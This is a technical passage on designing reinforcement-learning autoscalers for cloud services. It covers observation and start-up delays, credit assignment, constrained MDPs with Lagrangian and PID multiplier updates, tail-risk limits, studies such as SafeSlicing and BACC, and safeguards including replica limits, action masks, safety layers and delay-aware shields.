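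A simple way to handle random delays is to make every observation equally late. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays*, hold each observation until it reaches the maximum possible delay, then pass it to a method designed for fixed delays. In tests with maximum delays of 5, 10 and 20 steps, one such method, BPQL, performed almost exactly as well under random delays as it did when every observation had the maximum delay.

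The correction gives up the benefit of early readings. If an autoscaler's readings usually take 30 seconds but occasionally take 60, it would respond to every surge 30 seconds later. In the example, that would add 12,000 requests to the queue (400 × 30). The correction also needs a known maximum delay, and start-up times may not have one, because a replica can wait indefinitely when a customer's quota runs out.

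*Safe Networked Robotics with Probabilistic Verification* (Narasimhan, Bhat and Chinchali, 2023) keeps the fresh readings by including the current delay in the state, and builds a shield on that state for a remotely controlled car. The method still assumes a maximum delay and requires knowing how likely the delay is to change from one step to the next. Start-up delays are simpler for an autoscaler to handle because Kubernetes reports which replicas are ready. The state can include the number of pending replicas and how long each has waited, so the policy can distinguish a normal start from a stuck one.

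### Crediting the right action

Even with a complete state, the controller may learn from the wrong reward. A learning algorithm has to attribute each reward to the decision that produced it, a problem known as credit assignment. If a replica takes 90 seconds to start and the algorithm scores each decision after 15 seconds, it scores the decision to add a replica before that replica is running.

Delays are especially likely to distort rewards based on improvement. *SAIR* (2026), an autoscaler for machine-learning pipelines that uses a language model to choose actions, rewards reductions in latency and penalises increases in resource use. It scores each action in the following round, so the score depends on whether the action has taken effect by then. Suppose a similar controller gives equal weight to latency and resource use, with a latency baseline of 100 milliseconds and a budget of 20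 replicas. During a surge it orders five replicas, and over the next 15 seconds, before they start, latency rises from 200 to 260 milliseconds. The latency part of the reward is (200 − 260) ÷ 100 = −0.6, and if resource use counts from the moment of the order, that part is −5 ÷ 20 = −0.25. The total for the correct decision is −0.85, which is worse than the −0.6 for doing nothing. When the new replicas start and latency falls, the reward is credited to the controller's most recent action, which may have been to do nothing.

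Sintes and colleagues show the same error in Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-term value of each action in each state. With an action delay of k steps, the usual update pairs the decision made at time t with a reward caused by the decision made at t − k. If the state lists all the pending actions, the algorithm can still learn the right values, because the action that causes a later reward stays in the state until it takes effect. But learning is slower, because information about the reward passes back only one step at a time. They fix this by storing each decision for k steps and updating its value only when the reward it caused arrives. In their grid world, this made learning as fast as with observation delay alone.

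If the rewards depend on late measurements, as an autoscaler's do, the algorithm has to wait for those measurements too. In the example, it would store each decision for eight steps instead of six. But storing decisions does not separate the effect of new replicas from that of a simultaneous change in traffic. If the surge ends just as the new replicas start, the algorithm still credits the order with the fall in latency.

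Engineers can also have the policy make decisions less often. With a decision every 120 seconds instead of every 15, the total delay in the example becomes one step. Each order takes effect and its first results are visible before the next decision. The number of action histories for each observation falls from 390,625 to five. The discount factor must also change, because a γ of 0.99 per 15 seconds corresponds to about 0.92 per 120 seconds.

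Longer intervals between decisions slow the response. If the first high reading arrives just after a decision, the controller orders new replicas 150 seconds after the jump instead of 45. When they start, at 240 seconds, 96,000 requests are waiting instead of 54,000. Walsh and colleagues tested a similar strategy in which the agent waited after each action until it could observe the result. It did well in the maze, where waiting did little harm, but badly in a task with puddles, where the agent collected penalties while it stood in them. Harm also builds up in an overloaded service while its controller waits, so it is usually better to keep intervals short and record pending replicas.

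### Forecasting load instead

Another option is to forecast demand and order capacity early enough for it to be ready. This doesn't require reinforcement learning. A forecaster can learn from past traffic without trying different scaling decisions on users. It also avoids the credit-assignment problem, because traffic usually doesn't depend on how many replicas are running. Some production autoscalers, including DeepScaling, start from a load forecast.

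*Decomposing Predictive Kubernetes Autoscaling for Large Language Model Serving* used a simulator to measure the benefit of forecasting demand, with decisions every 15 seconds and a start-up delay of 180 seconds. Its controller smooths recent demand, measured in tokens, and extends the current trend linearly to when a new replica would be ready. This lookahead reduced the share of requests that missed their latency target from 20.9% to 1.44%, and adding a margin based on recent forecast errors reduced it to 0.54%. With a Kalman filter, a more complex forecaster, 5.9% of requests missed the target and the rate varied widely between runs, because the filter assumes steady trends and so handles sudden bursts poorly.

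The lookahead also roughly doubled the average number of replicas, from 4.8 to 9.9, so extra capacity accounts for some of the improvement. A fixed allocation of eight replicas did better than either forecaster, with 0.18% of requests missing the target, but eight was chosen after seeing the traffic, which an operator could not have done in advance. For a service with stable, predictable load, a fixed allocation may still be cheaper and more reliable.

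A test on a real Kubernetes cluster gave a similar result. With an artificial start-up delay of 60 seconds, the forecasting controller ordered its first extra replica about 45 seconds earlier than KEDA, and 3.7% of requests missed the target, compared with 63.5% under KEDA. Lookahead may not explain all of the improvement, because KEDA scaled on waiting requests alone, while the forecasting controller also counted requests in progress, which rose before a queue formed. The test covered one five-minute traffic pattern and at most four replicas.

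Forecasting reduces the harm from acting late but adds harm from wrong predictions. If traffic has been growing by two requests a second every second, a straight-line forecast 180 seconds ahead adds 360 requests a second to the current load. If growth then stops, the controller orders too much capacity until its estimate of the trend falls. *Learning to Remember* warns that small forecast errors can cause repeated scaling up and down, so its policy interprets recent history directly instead of using a separate forecast. Future load is still uncertain, and errors are harder to diagnose because the policy makes no explicit prediction that an operator can compare with the traffic that followed.

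## Writing service guarantees as constraints on learning

A learned autoscaler has to balance SLO violations against the cost of spare capacity. Its designer can combine the two in one reward, as FIRM does, or leave violations out of the reward and set a separate limit on them. A separate limit is closer to how operators write SLOs.

### Penalties and limits

With a penalty, the designer chooses how much a violation lowers the reward, but not how many violations will occur. The same weight can lead to few violations on one service and many on another. In the earlier example of FIRM's reward, a service that took twice the permitted time received a higher reward than one that met its target with idle machines. In *Learning to Remember*, the SLO term of the reward never falls below −1, so once latency is far enough above the threshold, further delay doesn't lower the term any more.

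In *Constraint-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Resource Orchestration in Mobile Networks*, Liu, Choi and Han (2021) tested fixed penalties on a small mobile network. Three virtual networks, or slices, shared its radio, transport and computing capacity, and each had a latency limit of 0.6 seconds. While the controller was learning, the slices met the limit only 57%, 23% and 43% of the time. Raising the penalty does not fully solve this problem, because too high a penalty can keep a controller from using smaller allocations that would also meet the limit.

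With a separate limit, the designer states the acceptable amount of violation and the learning algorithm finds the weight. The usual model is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which adds a cost cₜ to each step and a limit d on the total:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here J_R(π) is the expected discounted sum of rewards under policy π, and J_C(π) is the expected discounted sum of costs. For an autoscaler, the reward might be the negative of the number of replicas, and the cost might be 1 for each 15-second step that misses the SLO and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.99, limiting violations to 1% of steps means setting d to 0.01 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 1.

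Discounting fits SLOs poorly because it puts half the total weight on the first 17 minutes, whereas a monthly SLO weights every step equally. The examples below therefore treat J_C as a plain average, so a 1% limit is d = 0.01.

### Finding the price of a violation

Most methods for solving a CMDP start from the Lagrangian, which combines the reward and the limit:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

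The multiplier λ sets the penalty per unit of violation. If a fixed policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, so raising λ lowers L without bound. If the policy complies, the smallest value of L over λ is J_R(π), at λ = 0. Choosing the policy that maximizes this smallest value therefore gives the compliant policy with the highest reward.

In practice, the algorithm alternates between two steps. It trains the policy for a while with λ fixed, using the reward rₜ − λcₜ, and then adjusts λ. The slope of L with respect to λ is −(J_C − d), so a step of size η that lowers L gives

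λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

Suppose the limit is 1%, the measured violation rate is 5% and η is 10. Then λ rises by 10 × (0.05 − 0.01) = 0.4, for example from 1 to 1.4. Suppose also that adding one replica lowers the reward by 0.05 per step and the chance of a violation by four percentage points. When λ is 1, the replica reduces the expected penalty by 0.04 × 1 = 0.04, which is less than the lost reward. When λ is 1.4, it reduces the expected penalty by 0.056, so the policy should learn to add it. The replica becomes worthwhile once λ exceeds 1.25.

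The designer still has to tune λ's starting value and how fast it changes. Long and Fraysse (2024), in *Safe RL for Core Network autoscaling*, warn that the policy earns little reward if λ starts too high or changes too fast, and may break the limit if λ starts too low or changes too slowly. Liu, Choi and Han update λ less often than the policy, so that the policy has time to adapt to each new value. But a poor choice of η mainly affects how training proceeds, whereas a poor choice of FIRM's α changes the finished policy's objective.

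This method does not guarantee that the policy will stay within the limit during training. The penalty weight rises only after violations have happened, when some users' requests have already been slow. When the limit is tight, the weight also falls much more slowly than it can rise, because the measured violation rate can be up to 99 percentage points above a 1% limit but at most one point below it. In the example, reversing a single rise of 0.4 takes at least four updates without violations.

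### Staying closer to the limit during training

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, traced the problem to the form of the update. Because λ adds up past errors, it keeps rising until violations fall to the limit, by which time it is often too high. The policy then becomes too cautious, λ falls too far, and violations return. Engineers know this as integral control, and they usually steady it with two more terms. With e = J_C − d, the PID (proportional-integral-derivative) version is

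λ = max(0, K_P·e + K_I·Σe + K_D·Δe)

The proportional term, K_P·e, rises as soon as violations do and disappears when they return to the limit. The derivative term, K_D·Δe, responds to changes in the violation rate, so it can raise the penalty when violations climb from 0.2% to 0.8%, before they reach a 1% limit. Stooke and colleagues reported the best results at the time on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. The method reduces overshoot in practice, but it doesn't bound the violations of any particular policy, and it has three settings to tune instead of one.

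The sum Σe is still a weak point. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) notes that it grows quickly when the limit is tight and the first policy is unsafe, as is usual for an untrained autoscaler. Its method replaces the sum with a running average, so old errors gradually lose influence.

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) instead proposes CPO, which checks the cost limit d before each policy update. Using data from the current policy, CPO estimates the reward and cost of similar policies, then chooses the one with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is within d. These estimates are accurate only near the current policy, so CPO also limits how much the new policy's action probabilities can differ from the old one's by capping the KL divergence between them at a small value δ. To make the calculation practical, it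 approximates the reward and cost with linear functions and the divergence with a quadratic, as *TRC* (2023) describes.

CPO has a guarantee for each update, but a loose one:

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε ÷ (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest change in expected future cost, in any state, from taking one action under the new policy instead of the old. With γ = 0.99 and both δ and ε at 0.01, the second term is 14. A 1% limit corresponds to a discounted limit of d = 1, so the bound is 15, which corresponds to violations in 15% of steps. This is a worst case, and a tighter guarantee would require updates too small to be useful.

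The guarantee also assumes accurate calculations. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) notes that approximation errors can produce an update that breaks the limit. Its method shrinks such an update until the update passes the check, and if no nearby policy complies, it takes a recovery step that only reduces the constrained quantity. For an autoscaler, even a perfect check would cover only the traffic in the data, so an update that passes on Monday's traffic can still break the limit during a surge on Tuesday.

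### What an average permits

A 1% limit permits violations in 57.6 of a day's 5,760 steps, or 14.4 minutes. The constraint is the same whether those minutes are scattered through the day, which users would barely notice, or come in one block, which is an outage.

Counting steps also hides how many requests a violation affects. Suppose the outage comes at a peak of 1,400 requests a second, on a service that averages 500 over the day. It then affects 1.2 million requests, or 2.8% of the day's total, although the service missed its target for only 1% of the day. A cost equal to the share of all requests that were slow would fix this, but it would not distinguish scattered failures from one continuous block of them.

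Because J_C is an expected value, good days can also offset bad ones. A policy that meets the service target at every step for 99 days and misses it at every step on the hundredth has the same average as one that misses it at 1% of steps every day.

Tail-risk constraints address this last problem. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) presents algorithms for two kinds. A chance constraint limits the probability that the total cost of a run exceeds some level. A constraint on conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) limits the average cost of the worst runs, such as the worst 5%. If each run is a day, the steady policy has a CVaR of 1%. The other policy's worst five days in a hundred are one total failure and four perfect days, so its CVaR is 20%. A CVaR limit of 2% would therefore allow only the steady policy.

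Estimating CVaR requires a lot of data because only the worst runs determine the estimate. A hundred days contain five days in the worst 5%, so a controller would need a simulator to learn from enough of them. And since the CVaR depends on each day's total, it still treats a 14.4-minute outage the same as 58 scattered bad steps. The designer can change the cost to count only violations that last more than, say, a minute. The state must then include how long the current violation has lasted, or the policy can't tell which steps will count.

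### Whether an SLO is open to trade

Khilji and colleagues object to putting SLOs in the reward at all. They regard an SLO as an "operational invariant", a condition that the system must always maintain, and call it a "category error" to trade one against other goals. They propose hard constraints, expressed through CMDPs, as one alternative. They also argue that a single score can hide behaviour that an operator would want to know about.

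Most service-level objectives permit some failure. *Embracing Risk*, a Google chapter on setting reliability targets, gives the example of a service that must answer 99.99% of its 2.5 million daily requests, and so may fail 250 a day. Google tries to exceed such targets only slightly, because extra reliability costs money and slows the release of new features. When choosing a target, it also compares the cost of higher reliability with the revenue gained. For a service that earns $1 million, raising availability from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth about $900, so the improvement makes sense only if it costs less than that.

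The two positions are compatible if people make the trade when they choose d and the controller then treats d as fixed. Khilji and colleagues' objection therefore applies most strongly to a reward that lets the controller choose its own violation rate. Google itself treats one latency requirement as an invariant: advertisements must not slow down its search results.

However, a CMDP limits only the expected total of violations, so a policy can still violate the SLO at individual steps. The Lagrangian method enforces that limit by subtracting a weighted penalty for violations from the reward. A condition that must hold at every step, such as never allocating more capacity than exists, needs a limit on the actions themselves.

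### Two studies on mobile networks

Liu, Choi and Han's system, SafeSlicing, separates these two kinds of limit. It uses multipliers for average latency, and a second neural network adjusts each action to keep total use of each resource below 80%. It changes allocations every 15 minutes and treats a day as one training run. After training in a simulator and then on the test network, it gave these results:

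| Method | Average resource use | Average latency (limit 0.6 s) | Capacity limit broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeSlicing | 34.3% | 0.60 s | 0% |
| RCPO | 42.8% | 0.70 s | 12.7% |
| Fixed penalties | 47.1% | 0.71 s | 12.4% |

RCPO also uses multipliers but did hardly better than fixed penalties, so multipliers alone can't explain SafeSlicing's advantage. Much of that advantage seems to come from handling the capacity limit separately, because replacing the second network with simpler ways of correcting actions increased latency and resource use.

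SafeSlicing's average latency was exactly at the 0.6-second limit, with a variation of 0.03 seconds, so latency probably exceeded the limit some of the time. This is normal when minimising resource use under a limit on the average, because any slack allows further savings. An operator who wants a margin has to set a stricter limit than the SLO. Online learning needed 100 training runs, which would take 100 days on a live network at one decision every 15 minutes.

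Long and Fraysse's study at the telecoms company Orange is closer to ordinary autoscaling. The controller adds or removes one virtual machine at a time in a mobile core network, which connects phones to the internet. The reward favours memory use near 70% and penalises dropped sessions. A separate cost rises when new connections arrive faster than the software's recommended maximum, and a crash adds 10 to it. The total cost is limited to 2 per batch of 640 steps, roughly a day of traffic, which allows at most one crash every five batches on average.

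A simulator study compared several constrained versions of PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, with the ordinary version. Ordinary PPO had the most crashes and dropped calls. The version with a PID multiplier update had the fewest, and its crashes nearly stopped after 7,000 of the 48,000 training steps, but it used an average of 60 machines, compared with 45 for the version with the standard update. Ordinary PPO used more machines than the standard-update version and still crashed more often, so the constraint improved the controller's timing in adding capacity, as well as the amount it added.

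Long and Fraysse then trained the standard multiplier version on a real test platform with up to five machines, where scaling could take a few minutes. Over 3,000 steps and 134 hours, the platform crashed six times, about once every 22 hours. The simulator's limit would have allowed a total cost of about 9 over 3,000 steps, less than the cost of a single crash. The policy dropped far fewer sessions than two learned controllers without constraints and used fewer machines, averaging 2.9 compared with 3.1 and 4.6. But Long and Fraysse give no crash counts for those two controllers and did not test a rule-based autoscaler.

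### Constrained autoscaling in 2026

*Stabilizing Cloud Elastic Scaling with Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Workload Drift* (2026) also uses a CMDP, combining a multiplier with a penalty on large changes in the service's state from one step to the next. The penalty discourages reactions to noise, but it also applies to the large changes that a real surge requires. The paper reports fewer SLO violations and lower scaling costs than its baselines. However, its dataset, OpenRCA, consists of system failures recorded for testing fault diagnosis. A recording can't show how latency would have changed if the autoscaler had added more replicas, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method controls scaling.

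*SLO-Scaler*, another recent paper, keeps the limit on violations but replaces the learned policy with a forecast. It predicts the probability of an SLO violation and the uncertainty of that prediction, and uses both to avoid unnecessary scaling.

*BACC* (Liu, Farkiani et al., 2026) treats the violations an SLO allows as a budget for a fixed period. Its autoscaler forecasts peak demand and adds a margin based on recent forecast errors. The size of the margin depends on a risk tolerance, the accepted probability that demand will exceed planned capacity. At each decision, the autoscaler compares the measured violation rate with the limit and adjusts the tolerance accordingly, much as a multiplier is updated. If the limit is 5% and the measured rate is 8%, the tolerance falls by the difference, three percentage points. When the rate is below the limit, the tolerance rises by only a fifth of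 the difference.

They replayed a day of regular traffic and a day of bursty traffic on Kubernetes, three times each, with a limit of 5%:

| Traffic | Autoscaler | Requests that missed the SLO | Average replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | HPA | 1.94% | 7.9 |
| Regular | BACC | 3.80% | 6.6 |
| Bursty | HPA | 9.72% | 5.0 |
| Bursty | BACC | 4.34% | 7.5 |

On regular traffic, BACC saved replicas by letting nearly twice as many requests miss the target. That is an improvement if the operator sees the 5% as an allowance to use rather than as a last resort. On bursty traffic, BACC met the limit in all three runs, while the HPA never did. In simulations of five workloads, BACC succeeded in all 20 combinations of workload and target. The HPA succeeded in 16, and its four failures were all on the same bursty workload. The HPA used one processor target for all five workloads in each set of tests,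 so it might have done better with a processor target tuned for the bursty workload. Liu, Farkiani and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee compliance for every workload.

The margin comes from conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set a limit on future ones. *Joint SLA Admission and Risk Allocation for Cloud Resource Provisioning* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to decide how much processor and memory capacity to reserve when a shortage of either counts against the same 5% limit. Suppose the controller allows a 2.5% risk for each resource and has 192 hourly forecast errors for each. It sorts each resource's errors and adds the fourth largest to that resource's forecast. If the next error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, demand for each resource exceeds this total at most 2.5% of the time, so the chance of a shortage of either is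 at most 5%.

Splitting the risk equally between memory and the processor may not be the cheapest option, so the controller compares many splits. If spare memory is expensive, it can accept more risk for memory and less for the processor. It rejects any split that performed badly in some part of the history, or that the history is too short to support, and uses the cheapest of the rest. If none remain, it switches to a simpler rule, without a guarantee of meeting the target.

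The conformal guarantee applies to a split chosen in advance. The controller uses the same errors to set the margins and to pick the cheapest split, which favours splits that did well by luck. Xu and colleagues say that the guarantee does not extend to the selected split. In simulations with 384 hours of history, shortages occurred in 4.95% of hours on average, just within the limit, but 41 of 100 test periods exceeded it. Without the checks on each split, 40 exceeded it, so the checks made no real difference with that much history.

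Restrictions on scaling removed most of the method's benefit. When scaling was immediate, the method reduced shortages by 0.64 percentage points compared with always using the simpler rule. When changes took three hours to apply, had to be at least six hours apart, and came in fixed increments, the reduction was 0.11 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Xu and colleagues tested the three restrictions only together, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from the delay.

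A change in demand did more damage. After processor demand rose by 15% and memory demand by 25%, the controller was short of capacity in 62.74% of hours, compared with 7.9% for an alternative that adjusted its risk level after every hour and 6.64% for a simple rule that followed recent demand. Yet on the study's combined score for shortages, idle capacity and scaling, the controller did slightly better than the alternative and much better than the simple rule. A fixed penalty for shortages can therefore give a misleading ranking, even when a unit of shortage counts five times as much as a unit of idle capacity.

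### When violations are measured late

A multiplier is a feedback controller, so delay affects it much as delay affects a replica count. In the earlier example, raising λ from 1 to 1.4 was enough to make the extra replica worthwhile. Suppose the next three measurements still show 5% violations because they cover a period before the policy changed or before the new replica started. The algorithm then raises λ to 1.8, 2.2 and 2.6, so it corrects for the same violations four times.

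If violations then fall to 0.5%, λ drops by only 0.05 per update and takes 27 updates to return to 1.25. Until then, the policy keeps capacity whose cost would not be justified at the correct value of λ. Once λ falls below 1.25, the policy removes the replica, violations rise again, and the cycle can repeat.

A tight SLO makes this delay hard to avoid, since rare events take time to measure. Estimating a 1% violation rate to within half a percentage point takes about 1,600 independent steps, or 6.6 hours at 15 seconds each. Violations tend to cluster, so in practice it takes longer. With a shorter measurement period, λ would change in response to random variation in the measured rate.

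Designers can reduce the lag by using a cost that rises before users notice a problem. In Long and Fraysse's study, the cost starts to increase when connections arrive too fast, which can be well before a crash. The algorithm can also match each cost to the decision that caused it, as with delayed rewards. BACC allows for start-up time by assuming that the latest violation rate will continue until new replicas are ready and deducting those violations from the budget in advance. When replicas took two minutes to start instead of the assumed one minute, BACC still met all 20 simulated targets, using 1.1% to 4.6% more replicas.

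Some violations are not caused by a lack of capacity. If a database fails for an hour, every request may miss the SLO however many replicas are running. With an update every 15 minutes and the same η of 10, λ rises by 9.9 each time, or 39.6 in total. After the database recovers, λ can fall by at most 0.1 per update, so it takes more than four days to return to its old value, and the policy over-provisions for much of that time. If designers can identify such periods, they can exclude them when measuring violations. They can also cap λ, although a low cap may make the penalty too small to prevent violations that more replicas would fix.

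## Limiting and overriding the controller's actions

A limit on average cost influences what a policy learns, but the trained policy can still choose a harmful action at any step. Designers can stop some of these actions by putting checks between the policy and the service. The simplest checks are fixed limits on the number of replicas. More elaborate ones use a model to predict what could happen over the next few minutes.

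The examples below use the same service as before. Each replica handles 100 requests a second, measurements arrive 30 seconds late, the controller decides every 15 seconds, and a new replica takes 90 seconds to start.

### Minimum and maximum replicas

A minimum replica count protects users when the controller's measurements are wrong. If a reporting fault makes traffic appear to fall to zero, the policy may select zero replicas. A minimum of seven would keep enough running to serve 700 requests a second. The drawback is idle capacity whenever traffic is below that level, such as at night.

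A maximum replica count limits the bill when a controller keeps adding replicas needlessly, for example because a bug is using up processor time. But it also blocks expansion that the service needs. With a maximum of 12 replicas, the example service can answer at most 1,200 requests a second. If load jumps to 1,400, the queue grows by 200 requests every second until the surge ends, and the policy cannot stop it.

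A maximum chosen from past traffic can easily be too low. *Learning to Remember* set its maximum at 100 replicas to cover the heaviest peak in six samples of recorded traffic. The average test load was 4.7 times as high in the busiest sample as in the quietest. The original tests used only one of the lighter samples, and the paper notes that a maximum based on that sample would have been too low for the others.

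### Limits on each change

Rate limits like those in production autoscalers are especially useful while a policy is exploring, because random noise occasionally produces an extreme action. If an action would cut the service from 20 replicas to five, a limit of two replicas per decision leaves 18 running.

Removing replicas needs a stricter limit than adding them because a wrong removal takes longer to undo. The controller can remove an unnecessary replica within seconds, but after a wrong removal, the shortage takes 30 seconds to appear in the measurements and a replacement takes another 90 to start. The production rules that Straesser and colleagues copied therefore allowed the number of replicas to grow much faster than it could shrink.

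A limit on the size of each change does not stop small mistakes from adding up. At 1,400 requests a second, the example service needs at least 14 replicas. If it has 20 and the policy removes two every 15 seconds, the fourth decision leaves only 12. That happens 45 seconds after the first removal, when the delayed measurements still show enough capacity. A limit of six removals in any ten minutes would have stopped the policy at 14 and given it time to observe the effect.

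A limit on adding replicas delays the response to real surges, so it is usually better to keep that limit loose and the limit on removing them tight. This means paying for unneeded replicas after every false alarm.

### Masking impossible actions

A mask removes actions from a policy's options before the policy chooses one. Suppose a policy has five actions, from removing two replicas to adding two, and assigns a probability to each. When the service already has its maximum number of replicas, the mask sets the probabilities of both additions to zero and scales up the others so that they sum to one. This avoids wasting training on actions that would have no effect. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, several common learning algorithms, including PPO, have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions.

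Masks can cause harm if the designer misjudges what is impossible. For example, a mask that forbids new replicas when no machine has room for them would stop a Kubernetes cluster from growing, because the cluster autoscaler requests another machine only after the scheduler has failed to place a pod. Masking orders that exceed the customer's quota is safer, provided the controller checks the quota often enough to detect changes.

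A mask can also work alongside a learned constraint. Zhang, Ye and Strbac describe a scheduler in *Energy-Efficient Task Scheduling for Data Centers* that is meant to run computing tasks when electricity is cheap without missing their deadlines. One part of the policy picks the next task, and a second neural network estimates future deadline violations so that urgent tasks get priority. Another part of the policy picks the server, and a mask rules out servers without enough free processors or GPUs.

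In simulations based on production data from Alibaba, the scheduler's deadline violations averaged 0.18 with the safety mechanism and 1.11 without it, against a limit of 0.25. Its energy costs were 1.07% above the theoretical minimum with the mechanism and 3.85% above it without. Running tasks in order of arrival also met the deadline limit but cost 28.65% more than the minimum. The tests did not measure the effects of the mask and the network separately. Since the mask accounts only for the capacity available at that moment, the network is probably the main reason the scheduler met the deadline limit. Zhang and colleagues call their mask a shield, but the shields described below also account for what could happen later.

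### Letting the policy set the HPA's target

A policy can also set only the HPA's utilisation target and let the HPA choose the replica count. In *Learning to Remember*, the policy picks a target of 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% once a minute. The HPA then scales as usual, including its protections against missing readings and against removing replicas too quickly.

Restricting the policy to four utilization targets limits the damage that a bad choice can do. At a steady 700 requests a second, the targets call for 24, 14, 10 and 8 replicas. All four can serve the load, so the worst choice wastes money or leaves little room for a surge. However, the policy can only add capacity for a surge predicted ten minutes ahead by lowering the target, and a target of 30% provides at most about 3.3 times the capacity that the current load needs.

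The policy chose the 30% target most of the time, in all five training runs and on both clusters. The reward may have encouraged this, because part of it depends on how close processor use is to the target the policy chose. When processor use is 15%, roughly the average in the tests, this part is 0.91 for a target of 30%, 0.61 for 50% and 0.11 for 90%. A policy that keeps plenty of spare capacity can therefore increase its reward just by choosing the lowest target.

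The policy's advantage over the HPA is hard to interpret. The full policy could also double or triple the traffic that the gateway admitted, which the HPA could not do. Without that option, the policy kept average latency within the 50-millisecond limit for 97.5% of the run, compared with 43.5% for an HPA with a fixed 50% target. But the policy used 8.85 replicas on average, while the HPA used 1.52. The paper did not test an HPA with a fixed 30% target, which might have closed some of the gap. The low target is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because a version of the policy that received only the latest reading used a 90% target and still stayed within the limit for almost 98% of the run.

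### Moving to the nearest safe action

Fixed limits do not account for the system's current state. Removing three replicas may be harmless at night but may cause an outage at noon. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) use a model to predict whether an action will break a limit in the current state. If the model predicts that it will, a "safety layer" replaces it with the closest action predicted to stay within the limits. They designed the method for physical systems such as robots and data-centre cooling.

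The method tracks a measured quantity c that must stay below a limit C. A neural network learns from logged data how sensitive c is to each part of the action in the current state. If g is that sensitivity and a is the action, the predicted next value is

c′ ≈ c + g·a

Let μ be the action that the policy proposes. The safety layer finds the action closest to μ for which c′ is at most C. Because the model is linear in the action, the answer is a short formula:

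a = μ − λg, where λ = max(0, (c + g·μ − C) ÷ (g·g))

If the proposed action is safe, λ is zero and the action passes unchanged.

Suppose the example service has ten replicas at 70% utilisation, the limit is 85%, and the model estimates that each added replica lowers utilisation by seven percentage points. The policy proposes removing three replicas, so the predicted utilisation is 70 + 21 = 91%. Then λ is (91 − 85) ÷ 49 = 0.122, and the corrected action is −3 + 0.122 × 7 = −2.14. The controller can only remove whole replicas, so it removes two.

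The model predicts 84% utilisation after that cut, but the real figure is 700 ÷ 800 = 87.5%, which is over the limit. Each replica removed raises utilisation by more than the one before, which a linear model does not capture. The designer can compensate by setting the limit lower than necessary. Dalal and colleagues also left a small margin in their tests, where the controller had to keep a simulated object away from boundaries. After they trained the model on 1,000 runs of random actions per task, the controller learned each task without breaking a limit.

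Start-up delay is a bigger problem for autoscaling. A new replica has no effect for six steps, but the model predicts only one step ahead, so it would learn that adding replicas does nothing. The method is better suited to removing replicas or changing the processor limits of running ones, which take effect quickly. The formula also assumes that at most one limit matters at a time, but a service can be short of both processor time and memory. Because replica counts are whole numbers, a designer could instead check each possible action and mask the unsafe ones, which Dalal and colleagues consider more straightforward when the number of actions is finite.

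### Shields built from a safety game

An action can be safe now but make a later shortage unavoidable. Suppose a service can add one replica per step, each new replica starts within that step, and load can rise by 150 requests a second per step up to a maximum of 1,400. Ten replicas can handle 1,000 requests a second, which is enough for a current load of 900. But if load keeps rising at the maximum rate, it reaches 1,350 after three steps, and the service can handle only 1,300 even if the controller has added a replica at every step.

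A shield checks for such situations in advance. Its designer models the service as a game in which the controller sets the scaling action and the environment sets the next change in load. That change can be any the model allows, including the worst one. A state is unsafe if load exceeds capacity.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes an algorithm that works backwards from the unsafe states. It marks a state as dangerous if, whatever the controller does, a change in the environment can lead to an unsafe or dangerous state. It repeats this until it finds no more dangerous states. In the example, at a load of 900, running 10 replicas is dangerous but running 11 is safe. In each safe state, the shield permits every action that leads only to safe states, however the load changes.

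The shield can use its list of safe actions as a mask, so that the policy can choose only from that list, or it can replace unsafe actions after the policy chooses them. Replacement works with any learning algorithm, but the reward must be credited to the action actually taken. If the policy chooses to remove three replicas and the shield keeps them all, the algorithm must credit the resulting reward to keeping them. Otherwise it would learn to favor removing three.

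Planning for the worst case can be expensive, and traffic has no known maximum rate of growth. A probabilistic shield instead permits an action if the chance of reaching an unsafe state within a set number of steps can be kept below a threshold. In one of the overview's demonstrations, a simulated drone delivered packages among buildings, with a 5% chance at each step that wind would push it off course. With the shield's threshold set at 3% or 5%, the drone learned faster and earned more reward than with no shield or with a shield that allowed no risk.

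If a shield allows a 0.1% risk of a shortage at every decision and the policy always uses the full allowance, a controller that makes 5,760 decisions a day could still cause about six shortages a day. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) instead presents a method that guarantees a limit on the total probability of reaching an unsafe state, during training and afterwards. The method adds information to the state and restricts the available actions. It requires knowing the probability of every safety-related change, which for an autoscaler would include every possible change in traffic.

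### When the shield's information is late

An ordinary shield needs to know the current state, but an autoscaler sees only a past one. Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, built a shield that stays safe for any delay up to a stated maximum. It uses the same information as the augmented state described earlier: the last observation and the actions taken since. The method has four steps:

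1. Solve the game without delay to find the safe actions in every state.
2. Extend the solution to a delay of one step, then two, up to the maximum. For each observed state and list of pending actions, work out every state that the next observation could show. Permit only actions that are safe in all of those states when the delay is one step shorter. Discard states that the controller cannot keep safe at the shorter delay, since a longer delay cannot make them safe.
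3. While the controller is running, look up the last observed state and the pending actions. If the proposed action is on the permitted list, let it through.
4. Otherwise, find every state that the system could be in now. From the permitted actions, choose the one with the best average score over those states.

The score in the last step can be the number of moves to the nearest unsafe state, or the longest delay at which the controller could still keep the system safe. In tests on a small grid, both scores usually led to the same replacement action.

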